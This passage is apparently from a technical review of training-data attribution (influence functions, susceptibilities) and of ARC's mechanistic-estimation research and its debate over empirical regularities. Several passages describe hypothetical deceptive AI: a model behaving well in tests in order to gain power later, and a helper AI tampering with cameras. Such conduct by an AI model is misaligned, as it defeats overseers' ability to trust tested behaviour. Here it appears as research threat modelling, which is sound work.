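| "There are few cars", but not "There are all cars" | Up to 86% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative; word order in questions | Up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 30% |
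| Facts, model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

A plain word search found reflexive pronouns 100% of the time, so for that property the influence scores were a poor way to find the relevant sentences. For facts and two of the other grammatical properties, the influence scores did better than the search.

Many influential sentences lacked the property but were still related to it. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could support "the boy hurt himself". For facts, one of the three methods returned sentences naming only one of the two things in 66% of cases and both in 19%. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which scored highly partly because the researchers' adjustment to the scores favours very short texts.

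Some of these sentences may not be errors of the method, because a model may learn a fact from sentences that merely accompany it. Deleting the sentences that supported the Wikipedia model's facts lowered its accuracy on them by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%, so the model must often have relied on something else. Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without the related sentences, and they trained each model only once.

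### Removing the indirect evidence

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained five 67-million-parameter models on Wikipedia and calculated influence scores for 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that contained it and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. Then they retrained without those sentences, with the same starting weights and data order.

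For all 15 phenomena in all five models, removing the sentences chosen for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. These removals lowered accuracy on the targeted phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on each of the others by only 0.3.

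In one query, the model should prefer "themselves" to "itself" after a subject that contains a relative clause, such as "patients who can sell some couch". One of the influential sentences, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has the reflexive pronoun but no relative clause in its subject. On average, the influential sentences shared more grammatical structure with the phenomenon than random sentences did, and removing them did more damage than removing sentences chosen for shared vocabulary.

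So a high influence score can identify sentences that matter even when they lack the property. But Dai and colleagues used handwritten rules to recognise each phenomenon, and did not check by hand how many examples the rules had missed. The largest losses also tended to occur where the models had barely learned the phenomenon in the first place.

### Acting on influential examples

Developers want influence scores so that they can change a model by changing its data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this use by fine-tuning four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The target behaviour was declining to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. One example with a high positive score was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with the reply that she is fictional.

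The formula predicts that doubling the weight of such examples will strengthen the behaviour and deleting them will weaken it, with the reverse for examples at the other end of the ranking. Luo and colleagues tested both changes on 2.5% of the data. The effects were unstable, sometimes went in the wrong direction and were not reliably larger than those of changing random examples. Trying other weights didn't help.

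The researchers then kept the questions in the selected examples and rewrote the answers. Replacing an answer with a refusal to guess made the model decline to answer more often, and replacing it with a definite answer made it decline less often. Both effects were larger and lasted longer than when they rewrote random examples. Rewriting also worked on the examples whose scores implied that they would weaken the behaviour. The scores identified questions relevant to the behaviour but did not reliably predict the effect of the original answers.

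Deletion worked for Dai et al. but not for Luo et al., although both removed about the same share of the data. One possible reason is that Dai et al. trained from scratch, so the model had no other source for the grammar, while Luo et al. started from pretrained models, which may already have learned when to decline. Another is that Dai et al. calculated influence on the same kind of preference they later tested, while Luo et al. used the probability of some reference answers as a stand-in for what the model would write. Neither study separates these explanations.

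Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) also found that deletion worked in *Concept Influence*, which deals with emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets. Half the examples in each were harmful or wrong, such as bad medical advice. When they retrained the model without the highest-scoring examples, a judge rated it substantially less "evil". Deletion could remove a large part of the cause because so much of the data had the property.

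Kowal and colleagues argue that a single query tends to retrieve texts with similar wording, because its loss depends on its exact tokens. They therefore replace the query's loss with v·a(x), where a(x) is the model's activation on the query and v is a direction that represents a concept, found for instance by a probe:

influence of z on the concept = ∇(v·a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This version did best on all four datasets. A much simpler score, the dot product of v with the activations on the training example, was about 20 times faster and often nearly as good. The simple score involves no retraining or gradients, so on its own it shows only that an example resembles the concept; the retraining connects that resemblance to the model's behaviour.

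### Responses to a change in the distribution

A susceptibility measures how part of a network responds when the whole data distribution moves slightly, for example towards legal text or computer code. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, describe the move as a mixture in which h is the share of new data:

q_h = (1 − h) × original distribution + h × new distribution

Training produces one set of weights, but many nearby settings would do almost as well. Baker and colleagues give each setting w a probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w)), where L is the loss and nβ is a constant that controls how quickly the probability falls as the loss rises. An extra term keeps the settings close to the trained network. Let φ be any number that can be calculated from the weights, and ⟨φ⟩ its average over these settings. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which that average changes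 as new data enters the mixture:

χ = (1 / nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh, at h = 0

Baker and colleagues proved that this derivative equals a covariance:

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL), where ΔL(w) = loss on the new data − loss on the original data

Adding a share h of new data multiplies the probability of each setting by a factor proportional to exp(−nβhΔL). Settings that fit the new data well become more likely, and the average of φ moves towards its value in those settings. Suppose there are only two settings, equally likely at first. In the first, φ is 0.1 and ΔL is 0.5. In the second, φ is 0.3 and ΔL is 0.1. The covariance of φ and ΔL is −0.02, so χ is 0.02. The second setting fits the new data better, and as it becomes more likely, the average of φ rises from 0.2 towards 0.3.

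The covariance is useful because it involves only the original distribution. Researchers can sample nearby settings by taking small training steps with added noise and calculate the response to many shifts without retraining. If φ is the loss on a query and the shift is extra weight on one training example, the result is a form of influence function.

Baker and colleagues applied this to a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. For each head, φ was the increase in loss when only that head's weights varied. They calculated each head's susceptibility to thousands of individual tokens and looked for the main patterns in the resulting table. The largest pattern accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly the same for all heads and separated the beginnings of words from their endings.

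The next pattern divided the heads into two groups, one of which was the induction circuit. This circuit works like the n-gram heads described earlier and predicts "cat" after "the cat … the". The grouping matched one from earlier ablation experiments on the same network and appeared in all four training runs that Baker and colleagues examined, which is good evidence that susceptibilities reflect the network's workings. But a researcher who did not already know about the circuit might have overlooked the pattern, because it accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second.

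### Choosing data to produce a structure

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run the calculation backwards. If dh lists small changes to the weights of different pieces of data, and dμ lists the resulting changes in the averages, then

dμ = χ dh, and so dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ is now the whole table of susceptibilities and χ⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest change in the data that should produce the desired dμ. To strengthen the induction circuit, the formula recommends giving more weight to the tokens that score highest on the circuit's pattern. These are mostly tokens in repeated phrases.

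Wang and Murfet retrained the small transformer with the weight of those tokens set to 0, 1, 2 or 4, using four networks for each value. With a weight of 0, the circuit almost entirely failed to form. With 2 or 4, it formed earlier and became stronger, and networks with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. Removing the tokens also changed how the heads responded to numbers and parts of words, so the intervention was not perfectly selective. Repeated phrases are easy to find by other means, so the experiment is better evidence that the framework points to the right data than that the framework is needed to find it.

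The other main experiment is harder to explain without it. It used the bracket task from the discussion of attention patterns, in which a counting rule and a nesting rule both classify every training string correctly. Wang and Murfet tried to control which rule a network learns by changing how complex each solution is. Their measure of complexity, the local learning coefficient λ, depends on how quickly the region of good weight settings shrinks as the permitted loss gets smaller:

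λ = −log₂ (volume within ε/2 of the lowest loss / volume within ε), as ε approaches zero

A solution that tolerates many changes to its weights has a low λ. When two solutions fit n examples equally well, Bayesian inference in theory favours the first by odds of roughly n^(λ₂ − λ₁), ignoring smaller terms. With 1,000 examples and λ₂ − λ₁ = 1, the odds are about 1,000 to 1. It is a hypothesis that this also applies to ordinary training.

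Using 30 networks that followed the two rules to different degrees, Wang and Murfet looked for training strings whose susceptibilities differed most between the rules. They found two types and generated more of each:

- "Almost nested" strings, such as (()))), which are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets. More of these should make the nesting solution more complex.
- "Almost equal" strings, such as ))(), which have two brackets too many of one kind and spend much of their length with more closing than opening brackets. More of these should make the counting solution more complex.

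Researchers trained 100 networks on each version of the data and tested them on balanced but badly nested strings, which violate only the nesting rule.

| Training data | Average share of test strings rejected |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" strings | 49.7% |

Both rules reject every string that Wang and Murfet added, so the evidence against the counting rule, as Lovering and colleagues define it, stayed at zero. Yet the share of networks that learned each rule changed greatly. Counting the examples that contradict a shortcut would not have predicted this change.

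The "almost equal" data worked in a way that Wang and Murfet did not intend. In measurements on 15 existing networks, it lowered the complexity of both solutions, but lowered the nesting solution's complexity more. They suggest that the added data was too large a change for a method based on derivatives. The procedure also required networks that already followed each rule, so someone with only networks that follow the shortcut could not measure the difference between the two solutions.

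### Whether the responses are reproducible

Truong (2026) objects in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* that work on susceptibilities does not address whether a response is reproducible. A susceptibility is an average over weight settings sampled near one network. If training continued on changed data, the result would also depend on chance, and two continuations from the same network might differ as much as continuations from different networks.

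Truong measured this for another kind of disturbance. A one-layer transformer learned addition on a clock with 97 hours, and at 114 points in its various training runs Truong tripled the weight decay for 200 steps. From each point, training continued three times with different random batches, and each continuation had an undisturbed twin for comparison. The measure of reproducibility was

ρ = variance between starting points / (variance between starting points + variance between continuations)

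After 500 steps, real differences between the starting points accounted for 0.1334 / (0.1334 + 0.0095) = 0.93 of the variation. This share fell to 0.59 after 1,000 steps and 0.53 after 2,000, as chance differences accumulated.

Truong changed the training method and not the data, so these results do not show that susceptibilities are unreliable. They do show that a response can be reproducible over a short period and much less so over a longer one, and the data interventions that interest developers last for thousands of steps. The retraining experiments answer part of this objection. In the bracket task, all 100 networks trained with extra "almost nested" strings learned the counting rule, despite different random seeds and data orders. This response to a large change was highly reproducible, but it doesn't show how accurately a single susceptibility predicts the size of a response. Baker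 and colleagues also acknowledge that it is poorly understood how their sampling settings affect the estimates.

### What attribution can say about shift

All these methods describe what would happen if the training data changed, but the fourth question about a regularity usually concerns how a finished network will perform on new data. To answer it, researchers need the network's loss on the new data, which they can measure directly if they have some. The methods are more useful for explaining a failure under distribution shift, or for preventing one by changing the data before training.

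| Form | Change it describes | Where it becomes unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Datamodel | Leaving out any group of training examples | Groups whose removal changes the mix of data a great deal |
| Influence function | Slightly more or less weight on one example | Large changes, and examples that matter only as a group |
| Susceptibility | A slight move of the whole distribution in a chosen direction | Large moves |

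A datamodel can explain a failure on shifted data because the test photograph it is computed for can come from any source. Researchers could compute one for a photograph of a cow on a beach and see which training photographs of camels make the network less likely to classify it correctly. But they fit the datamodel's weights using random subsets of the training set, and nearly all of these have about the same proportion of camels on sand as the full set. The weights are therefore weaker evidence of what would happen if researchers removed all the photographs of camels on sand at once. A datamodel also has no weights for photographs outside the training set, so it can't predict the benefit of collecting new ones.

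An influence function can score a new example as easily as an old one, and its query can come from shifted data. However, a shift such as reversing the backgrounds greatly changes many examples, and the results of Luo and colleagues are a reason not to trust a sum of small predicted effects.

Only a susceptibility includes the shift in its definition, so researchers must specify which shift they mean. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, used susceptibilities to choose training data. They trained a transformer to generate 16-by-16 grids in which a connected path of filled cells runs from bottom to top. A parameter h, between 0.35 and 0.6 in training, controlled how densely the rest of the grid was filled. They calculated the susceptibility to h from the cells that had to be filled for a path to exist, and concluded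 that sparser grids would make the path rule easier to learn. When they retrained with more sparse grids, the network learned faster to produce paths, and with more dense grids it learned more slowly. The loss at each density and the size of its gradient did not predict this as clearly.

The prediction concerned a change in the training mix within a range the network had already been trained on. For a distribution without a natural parameter, Hitchcock and colleagues create one by multiplying each example's probability by exp(hψ). Here ψ is any measurable property, such as the total force of the collisions in a simulation of moving particles. In the cow and camel example, ψ could be +1 for photographs in which the background matches the animal and −1 for the rest. A negative h would weaken the correlation, but no value of h would add a snow-covered field if the training set had none.

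## Separating facts about the data from the workings of the network

Data attribution is the study of how a network would differ if its training data had been different. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has proposed a way to explain the network that training actually produced. Researchers would learn facts about the inputs from examples, take those facts as given, and calculate the network's behaviour from its weights.

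The cow classifier shows why this split is useful. The data contain a regularity: 95% of cows stand on grass and 95% of camels stand on sand. The network's weights make it answer "cow" whenever it detects grass. Together, these facts imply 95% accuracy. If the backgrounds are reversed, both percentages fall to 5% but the weights stay the same, so we can predict 5% accuracy before anyone takes the new photographs. We couldn't predict this from the original accuracy alone, because that figure depends on both the photographs and the network.

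### Heuristic explanations and mechanistic estimates

ARC wants to know how often a network will do something rare and dangerous that ordinary testing may never reveal. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple case in which a catastrophe requires three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this probability directly would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs, while measuring the three conditions separately would take about 3 million.

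Researchers deduce a mechanistic estimate from a network's structure instead of generalising from a sample of its outputs. Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input, so there are 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a first look at its structure suggests an average output of 0. A researcher then tries 100 inputs and gets the output 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but the mechanistic estimate would be 100 / 1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because only the 100 known outputs change and the estimated average for the rest stays at 0. If the network does output 1 on every input, ARC believes that a short explanation exists, but the estimate should not rise to 1 until that explanation is available.

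ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Mike Winer of ARC, 2026) gives the working rule of never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. The rule applies to single neurons and anything else computed from the weights, as well as to the whole network. It seems unreasonable for an ordinary program, but it makes more sense for a network that might behave well only during tests, since such a network would also give 100 reassuring answers in a row.

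The structure behind such an estimate comes from a heuristic explanation. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes this as a best guess that assumes no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. For example, treating the digits of π as random gives the estimate that one in ten is a 0. Unlike a proof, the guess can be revised if someone finds more structure. ARC does not expect people to read the explanations of large networks, which might be as long as the list of weights. An algorithm would read them and produce the estimates.

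### "Obama", apples and the Moon

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, argued later that year that empirical regularities were the most likely reason the plan would fail. For example, GPT-2 predicts "Obama" after "Barack". The full reason involves the 2008 election and the history that led to it, none of which is inside GPT-2. Anyone explaining the network therefore has to treat the pairing as a brute fact, like an entry in an n-gram table.

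Someone could also accept "the model behaves nicely when the prompt asks it to" without explanation, since it held in every test and the training data presumably caused it. That would defeat the purpose of the research, because a model might behave nicely in tests as a way of gaining power later, and a useful explanation would have to reveal that reasoning if it was there. This leaves open where to draw the line between facts to accept and facts to explain.

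According to Matolcsi, ARC in 2025 did not plan to separate facts about the data from the workings of the network. A scoring rule would measure the quality of explanations, and a search with limited compute would work on whatever was most important and easiest to explain. Matolcsi objects that the search could use its compute on the wrong things. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. A search for better explanations would then work toward rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never had, and might run out of compute before it reached anything related to deception.

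This matters because ARC's plan depends on finding explanations without too much computation. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* conjectures that finding an explanation is no harder than finding and running the model, so the search could run alongside training. That limit does not apply to a theory the model never found. For example, when the transformers trained on simulated orbits could see 100 past positions, they represented the shape of the ellipse more accurately than the force, although Newton's law accounts for both.

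Matolcsi doubts that the obvious answer, explaining only as much as the model knows, has a clear meaning. One of the networks ARC studied finds the second-largest number in a list, and it is hard to say what such a network "understands". The rule also causes trouble when a model uses outside tools. A model that solves problems by running Python code succeeds partly because Python works, so an explanation limited to the model's beliefs about Python would account for its confidence but not its success.

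### The reply from 2026

Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, replied to the critique in 2026 after returning to the organisation. ARC had been willing to accept some logical facts as brute facts, for example that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Christiano agrees that this was dangerous, because anyone who accepts the queen's value without an explanation has little reason to demand one for "the model tells the truth".

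ARC now aims to explain everything about a system that is purely computational. For example, the effect of losing a queen on a chess network's chance of beating another network can be calculated from the rules of chess and the two networks' weights, which are all completely specified. Christiano expects a mechanistic estimate of that effect to be more accurate than an estimate from playing a number of games. ARC accepts facts without explanation only where the inputs come from an unknown distribution. By this standard, AlphaZero has no empirical regularities. It learned board games without a training set, and Winer points out that a short program and a random seed are in principle enough to specify it.

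| Statement | What makes it true | Treatment under the 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| "Obama" usually follows "Barack" | What people write | Learn it from examples and take it as given |
| The calculator that a model uses gives correct answers | The model's environment | Learn it from examples and take it as given |
| Losing a queen makes a chess network less likely to win | The rules and the networks' weights | Calculate it |
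| The model behaves nicely when asked | The prompts and the model's weights | Learn facts about the prompts, then calculate the behaviour |

A complete explanation does not have to give a reason for everything. ARC gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits, of which only the first ten affect the output. Those ten bits have 1,024 possible settings, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of them. The explanation should include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, but not the 49%, which has no reason behind it. The estimating algorithm can find that figure by trying all 1,024 settings or, if it has less time, by trying some of them and assuming that the rest are split evenly.

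This partly answers the objection about budgets. According to Christiano, ARC now imagines a single explanation, roughly as large as the network, that covers all the structure the network has learned. Accidental details count towards the running time of the estimates, so searching for an explanation no longer requires deciding which behaviours should be explained.

Christiano accepts that the choice remains for the data. ARC would like to record roughly the same facts as the model has learned. It proposes to represent them as flexibly as machine learning does, and to train this description to predict the quantities that matter for the model's loss. The argument is that a description containing everything needed to predict the loss also contains at least everything the model could have learned about its environment. Among such descriptions, those with simpler facts are preferable, and Christiano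 thinks this preference removes the need to draw a line.

The cow classifier shows why predicting the loss is a sensible target. If the description of the photographs left out backgrounds, the predicted accuracy of the background rule would be 50%, because nothing in the description would link grass to cows. The rule's measured accuracy on the training photographs is 95%, so the gap would show that the description was missing a fact.

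### Whether simplicity draws the line

For the two opening examples, simplicity gives the right answer by a wide margin. ARC measures the quality of an explanation in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains once the explanation is given

In ARC's worked example, a circuit with eight inputs always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs contributes one bit of surprise, for a total of 256. Noting that the last step is an OR, which is true three-quarters of the time on random inputs, takes 1 bit to state and reduces the total to about 107. The complete explanation, that half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other half, takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

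Facts about data can be measured in bits in the same way. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so naming one token takes about 16 bits. Stating that "Obama" follows "Barack" with a certain probability takes perhaps 40 bits. Suppose the pair occurs 950 times in a text, and that without the rule "Obama" would have a probability of 0.0001 each time. Encoding those 950 occurrences of "Obama" would then take about 12,600 bits. If the rule raises the probability to 0.95, encoding them takes about 70. The rule saves about 12,500 bits, far more than the 40 needed to state it, and explaining it further helps only if a shorter account exists. ARC makes the same point about a lookup table of memorised facts, which is a good enough explanation if no other has a lower total.

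"Model M behaves nicely when asked" takes a very long description when treated as a hypothesis about the data. In Christiano's version, nature draws inputs at random and throws away any on which M would misbehave, so stating the hypothesis requires specifying M. Even the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million weights, or about 2 billion bits at 16 bits per weight. If each test has even odds of success, 1,000 successes in a row carry only 1,000 bits of surprise, so no sensible learner would adopt a 2-billion-bit hypothesis to explain them.

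But the calculation only works if the bits needed to specify M are counted. Someone explaining a network already has its weights, and if the description of the data could refer to "this network" without counting the bits that specify it, the hypothesis would take a few dozen bits and save 1,000. Simplicity therefore rules out the dangerous brute fact only in combination with another rule, that the facts about the data must be stated without reference to the network. This second rule does more than simplicity to exclude the brute fact, and it is close to the distinction in Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) between "learning about the environment" and "testing computational machinery".

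With the rule in place, a description of the data can safely include some short facts about niceness, such as "In the training text, polite requests usually get polite replies." This is a fact about what people write, and it does not determine how a particular model will behave. One model might be polite because it imitates such text, and another because it has recognised a test. The fact about the text is the same for both, so we have to distinguish them by calculating from the weights.

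Simplicity helps less with the apples and the Moon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each fact about falling or orbiting takes 20 bits to state separately, while the law of gravity takes 200 bits and each fact then takes only 5. Two facts take 40 bits to list separately and 210 with the law, but 100 facts take 2,000 bits to list separately and only 700 with the law. Which description is shorter therefore depends on how many such facts the data contain, not on whether the model has connected them.

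Christiano answers that gradient descent should find roughly the same patterns when it learns the description as it did when it trained the model. This is plausible but not guaranteed. The orbit transformers were all trained on planets that obeyed the same law, but they differed in which description of that law they represented best. Such a mismatch need not make the estimates wrong. If the description includes gravity and the model doesn't, gravity still implies that apples fall, so the mismatch just wastes computation. The error is serious when the model relies on a pattern that the description lacks.

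A preference for simple facts fails most clearly when the environment contains other agents. People explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that the staff are competent and want to keep the shelves full, without knowing where the food comes from. Matolcsi applies this to an AI that guards a diamond and has built another AI to help. "The helper is competent, and its goal is for the cameras to show the diamond" is a short statement about the environment that predicts the camera images well. But it is equally true whether the helper protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras, so a preference for simple facts would select a statement that leaves out this important difference.

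Christiano agrees that the model's overseers would be uncertain about the new AI, and adds that the model would be too. ARC's methods are meant to align the systems they are applied to, and he does not claim that they guarantee anything about the systems those systems build. This limit is reasonable, but it means that the line protects against a deceptive network only when the deception happens inside the network being analyzed.

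### Why ARC would trust samples of the data

The proposal seems inconsistent. It doesn't let researchers assume that a network's untested behaviour resembles its tested behaviour, but it lets them assume that future inputs resemble past ones. Winer admits that the meaning of "mechanistic" becomes even less clear here. Someone has to count how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework and how often they ask for advice about relationships, because no calculation could show this.

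Winer argues that a sample of a network's behaviour may be misleading in the respects that matter, because gradient descent has repeatedly adjusted the weights to make that behaviour look good to people, and possibly to fool them. Nothing has adjusted nature in this way, so a sample of homework questions is very unlikely to be misleading in those respects. Winer makes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples in the training data.

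The argument is much weaker for some other kinds of data than for photographs of cows. Some of the text that models now process was written by other models, which were also trained by gradient descent. In a long conversation, the later messages depend on the model's own earlier replies, so a fact about the inputs is partly a fact about the network.

Nature is not an adversary, which is a reason to trust a sample of photographs as evidence about its source. But even with photographs, the next inputs may come from a different source. For example, a classifier that learned to recognize cows from photographs taken in pastures can fail on a cow on a beach, even though nobody chose the pastures to fool it.

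Christiano acknowledges that the learned description of the data has to generalise well. The proposal would replace the hope that the network keeps behaving well with a calculation, but it would still rely partly on the hope that the description of the data generalises.

### Estimating an average from 100 draws

In Winer's simplest illustration, the input is a single number x drawn from a Gaussian distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. The task is to estimate the average of some function f(x) from T samples. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 1, T = 100, and f(x) = x² stands in for the network. The average of x² is the mean squared plus the variance, so the right answer is 1² + 1 = 2.

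The ordinary method squares each of the 100 numbers and takes the average. Write x = 1 + z, where z is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

x² = 1 + 2z + z²

The variance of 2z is 4, the variance of z² is 2, and the two are uncorrelated, so the variance of x² is 6. The expected squared error of an average of 100 such values is 6 / 100 = 0.06.

The alternative uses the draws only to learn about the data. It estimates the mean as m, the average of the 100 numbers, and then calculates m² + 1 from the formula. If m = 1 + d, the error is

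(m² + 1) − 2 = 2d + d²

Since d has variance 1/100, the expected square of this error is 4 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.01² = 0.0403. The ordinary method would need about 149 draws to do as well.

| Method | Uses the draws to estimate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Square each draw and average | The average of x² | 0.06 |
| Estimate the mean, then calculate | The mean of x | About 0.04 |

Both errors shrink in proportion to 1/T, apart from the tiny second term, so the gain is a smaller constant factor, and it comes entirely from knowing the variance. The ordinary method in effect estimates the average of z² from the sample, although the researcher already knows that it is 1. If the researcher had to estimate the variance from the same draws in the usual way, as v = (average of x²) − m², then m² + v would equal the average of x², and the advantage would disappear.

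A false assumption causes a larger error. If the true variance were 2, the right answer would be 3, but the calculation would still give about 2, with a squared error of about 1 however many draws the researcher collected. Averaging the squares of 100 draws would give a squared error of 0.16, and more draws would reduce it. The method's accuracy depends on the assumed family of distributions, which is why Winer says ARC probably needs some prior knowledge of how the inputs are distributed.

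The advantage is larger for rare events, which are ARC's main concern. Suppose a network does something dangerous whenever x is above 4. With a mean of 1, the true probability of this is 0.00135. In 87% of samples of 100 draws, no draw is above 4, so the ordinary estimate is zero. Estimating the mean first typically gives a value between 0.9 and 1.1, and therefore a probability between 0.0010 and 0.0019. This too depends on the distribution being Gaussian far from its centre, where the sample contains almost no evidence.

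Keeping the two parts separate also makes it easy to account for a specified shift in the data. If the mean moves to 2, the researcher can calculate the new average of x² as 2² + 1 = 5 without drawing new samples. The average of squares from the old samples stays near 2. But the researcher must be given the new mean, and a shift that changed the shape of the distribution would need a different formula.

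### What ARC has not yet done

A trained network has no formula as easy to work with as x², and ARC's results so far are for much simpler cases. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* covers multilayer perceptrons (plain feed-forward networks) with random weights and inputs from an exactly known Gaussian distribution. The method follows the means, covariances and some higher-order statistics of the activations from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. With four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It relies on the activations being close to Gaussian. In a trained network, particular higher-order statistics can matter much more, and an explanation would have to specify which ones to follow.

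Christiano wrote in a comment on *Returning to ARC* that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard, and that real data would come later. Winer writes that ARC has spent "very little time thinking concretely about these problems", but believes that they have recently turned from a mystery into a series of bounded technical questions. Winer gives two examples of suitable priors, a Gaussian with unknown mean and covariance and the output of a diffusion model with random parameters, but neither is close to the messages that people send to a chatbot.

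One proposed way to avoid the issue is to let a generative network define the inputs. The generator turns random Gaussian numbers into realistic text, so every question about the model becomes a question about two networks and a known distribution. Matolcsi objects that the problem remains, because the generator learned from real data and its behaviour would also need explaining. In a separate exchange about the critique, a researcher at ARC came to agree with Matolcsi that no realistic application can avoid empirical regularities, since any model worth worrying about will have trained on real data.

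Christiano and Matolcsi still disagreed about the order of work. ARC expects the question to become more concrete once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, and Christiano thinks ARC could then test the separation fairly quickly. Matolcsi suspects a method for explaining even a varied set of small networks would already have to solve something like the separation problem. Christiano counts the extension to models trained on real-world data among ARC's most ambitious goals, and he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving those goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary.
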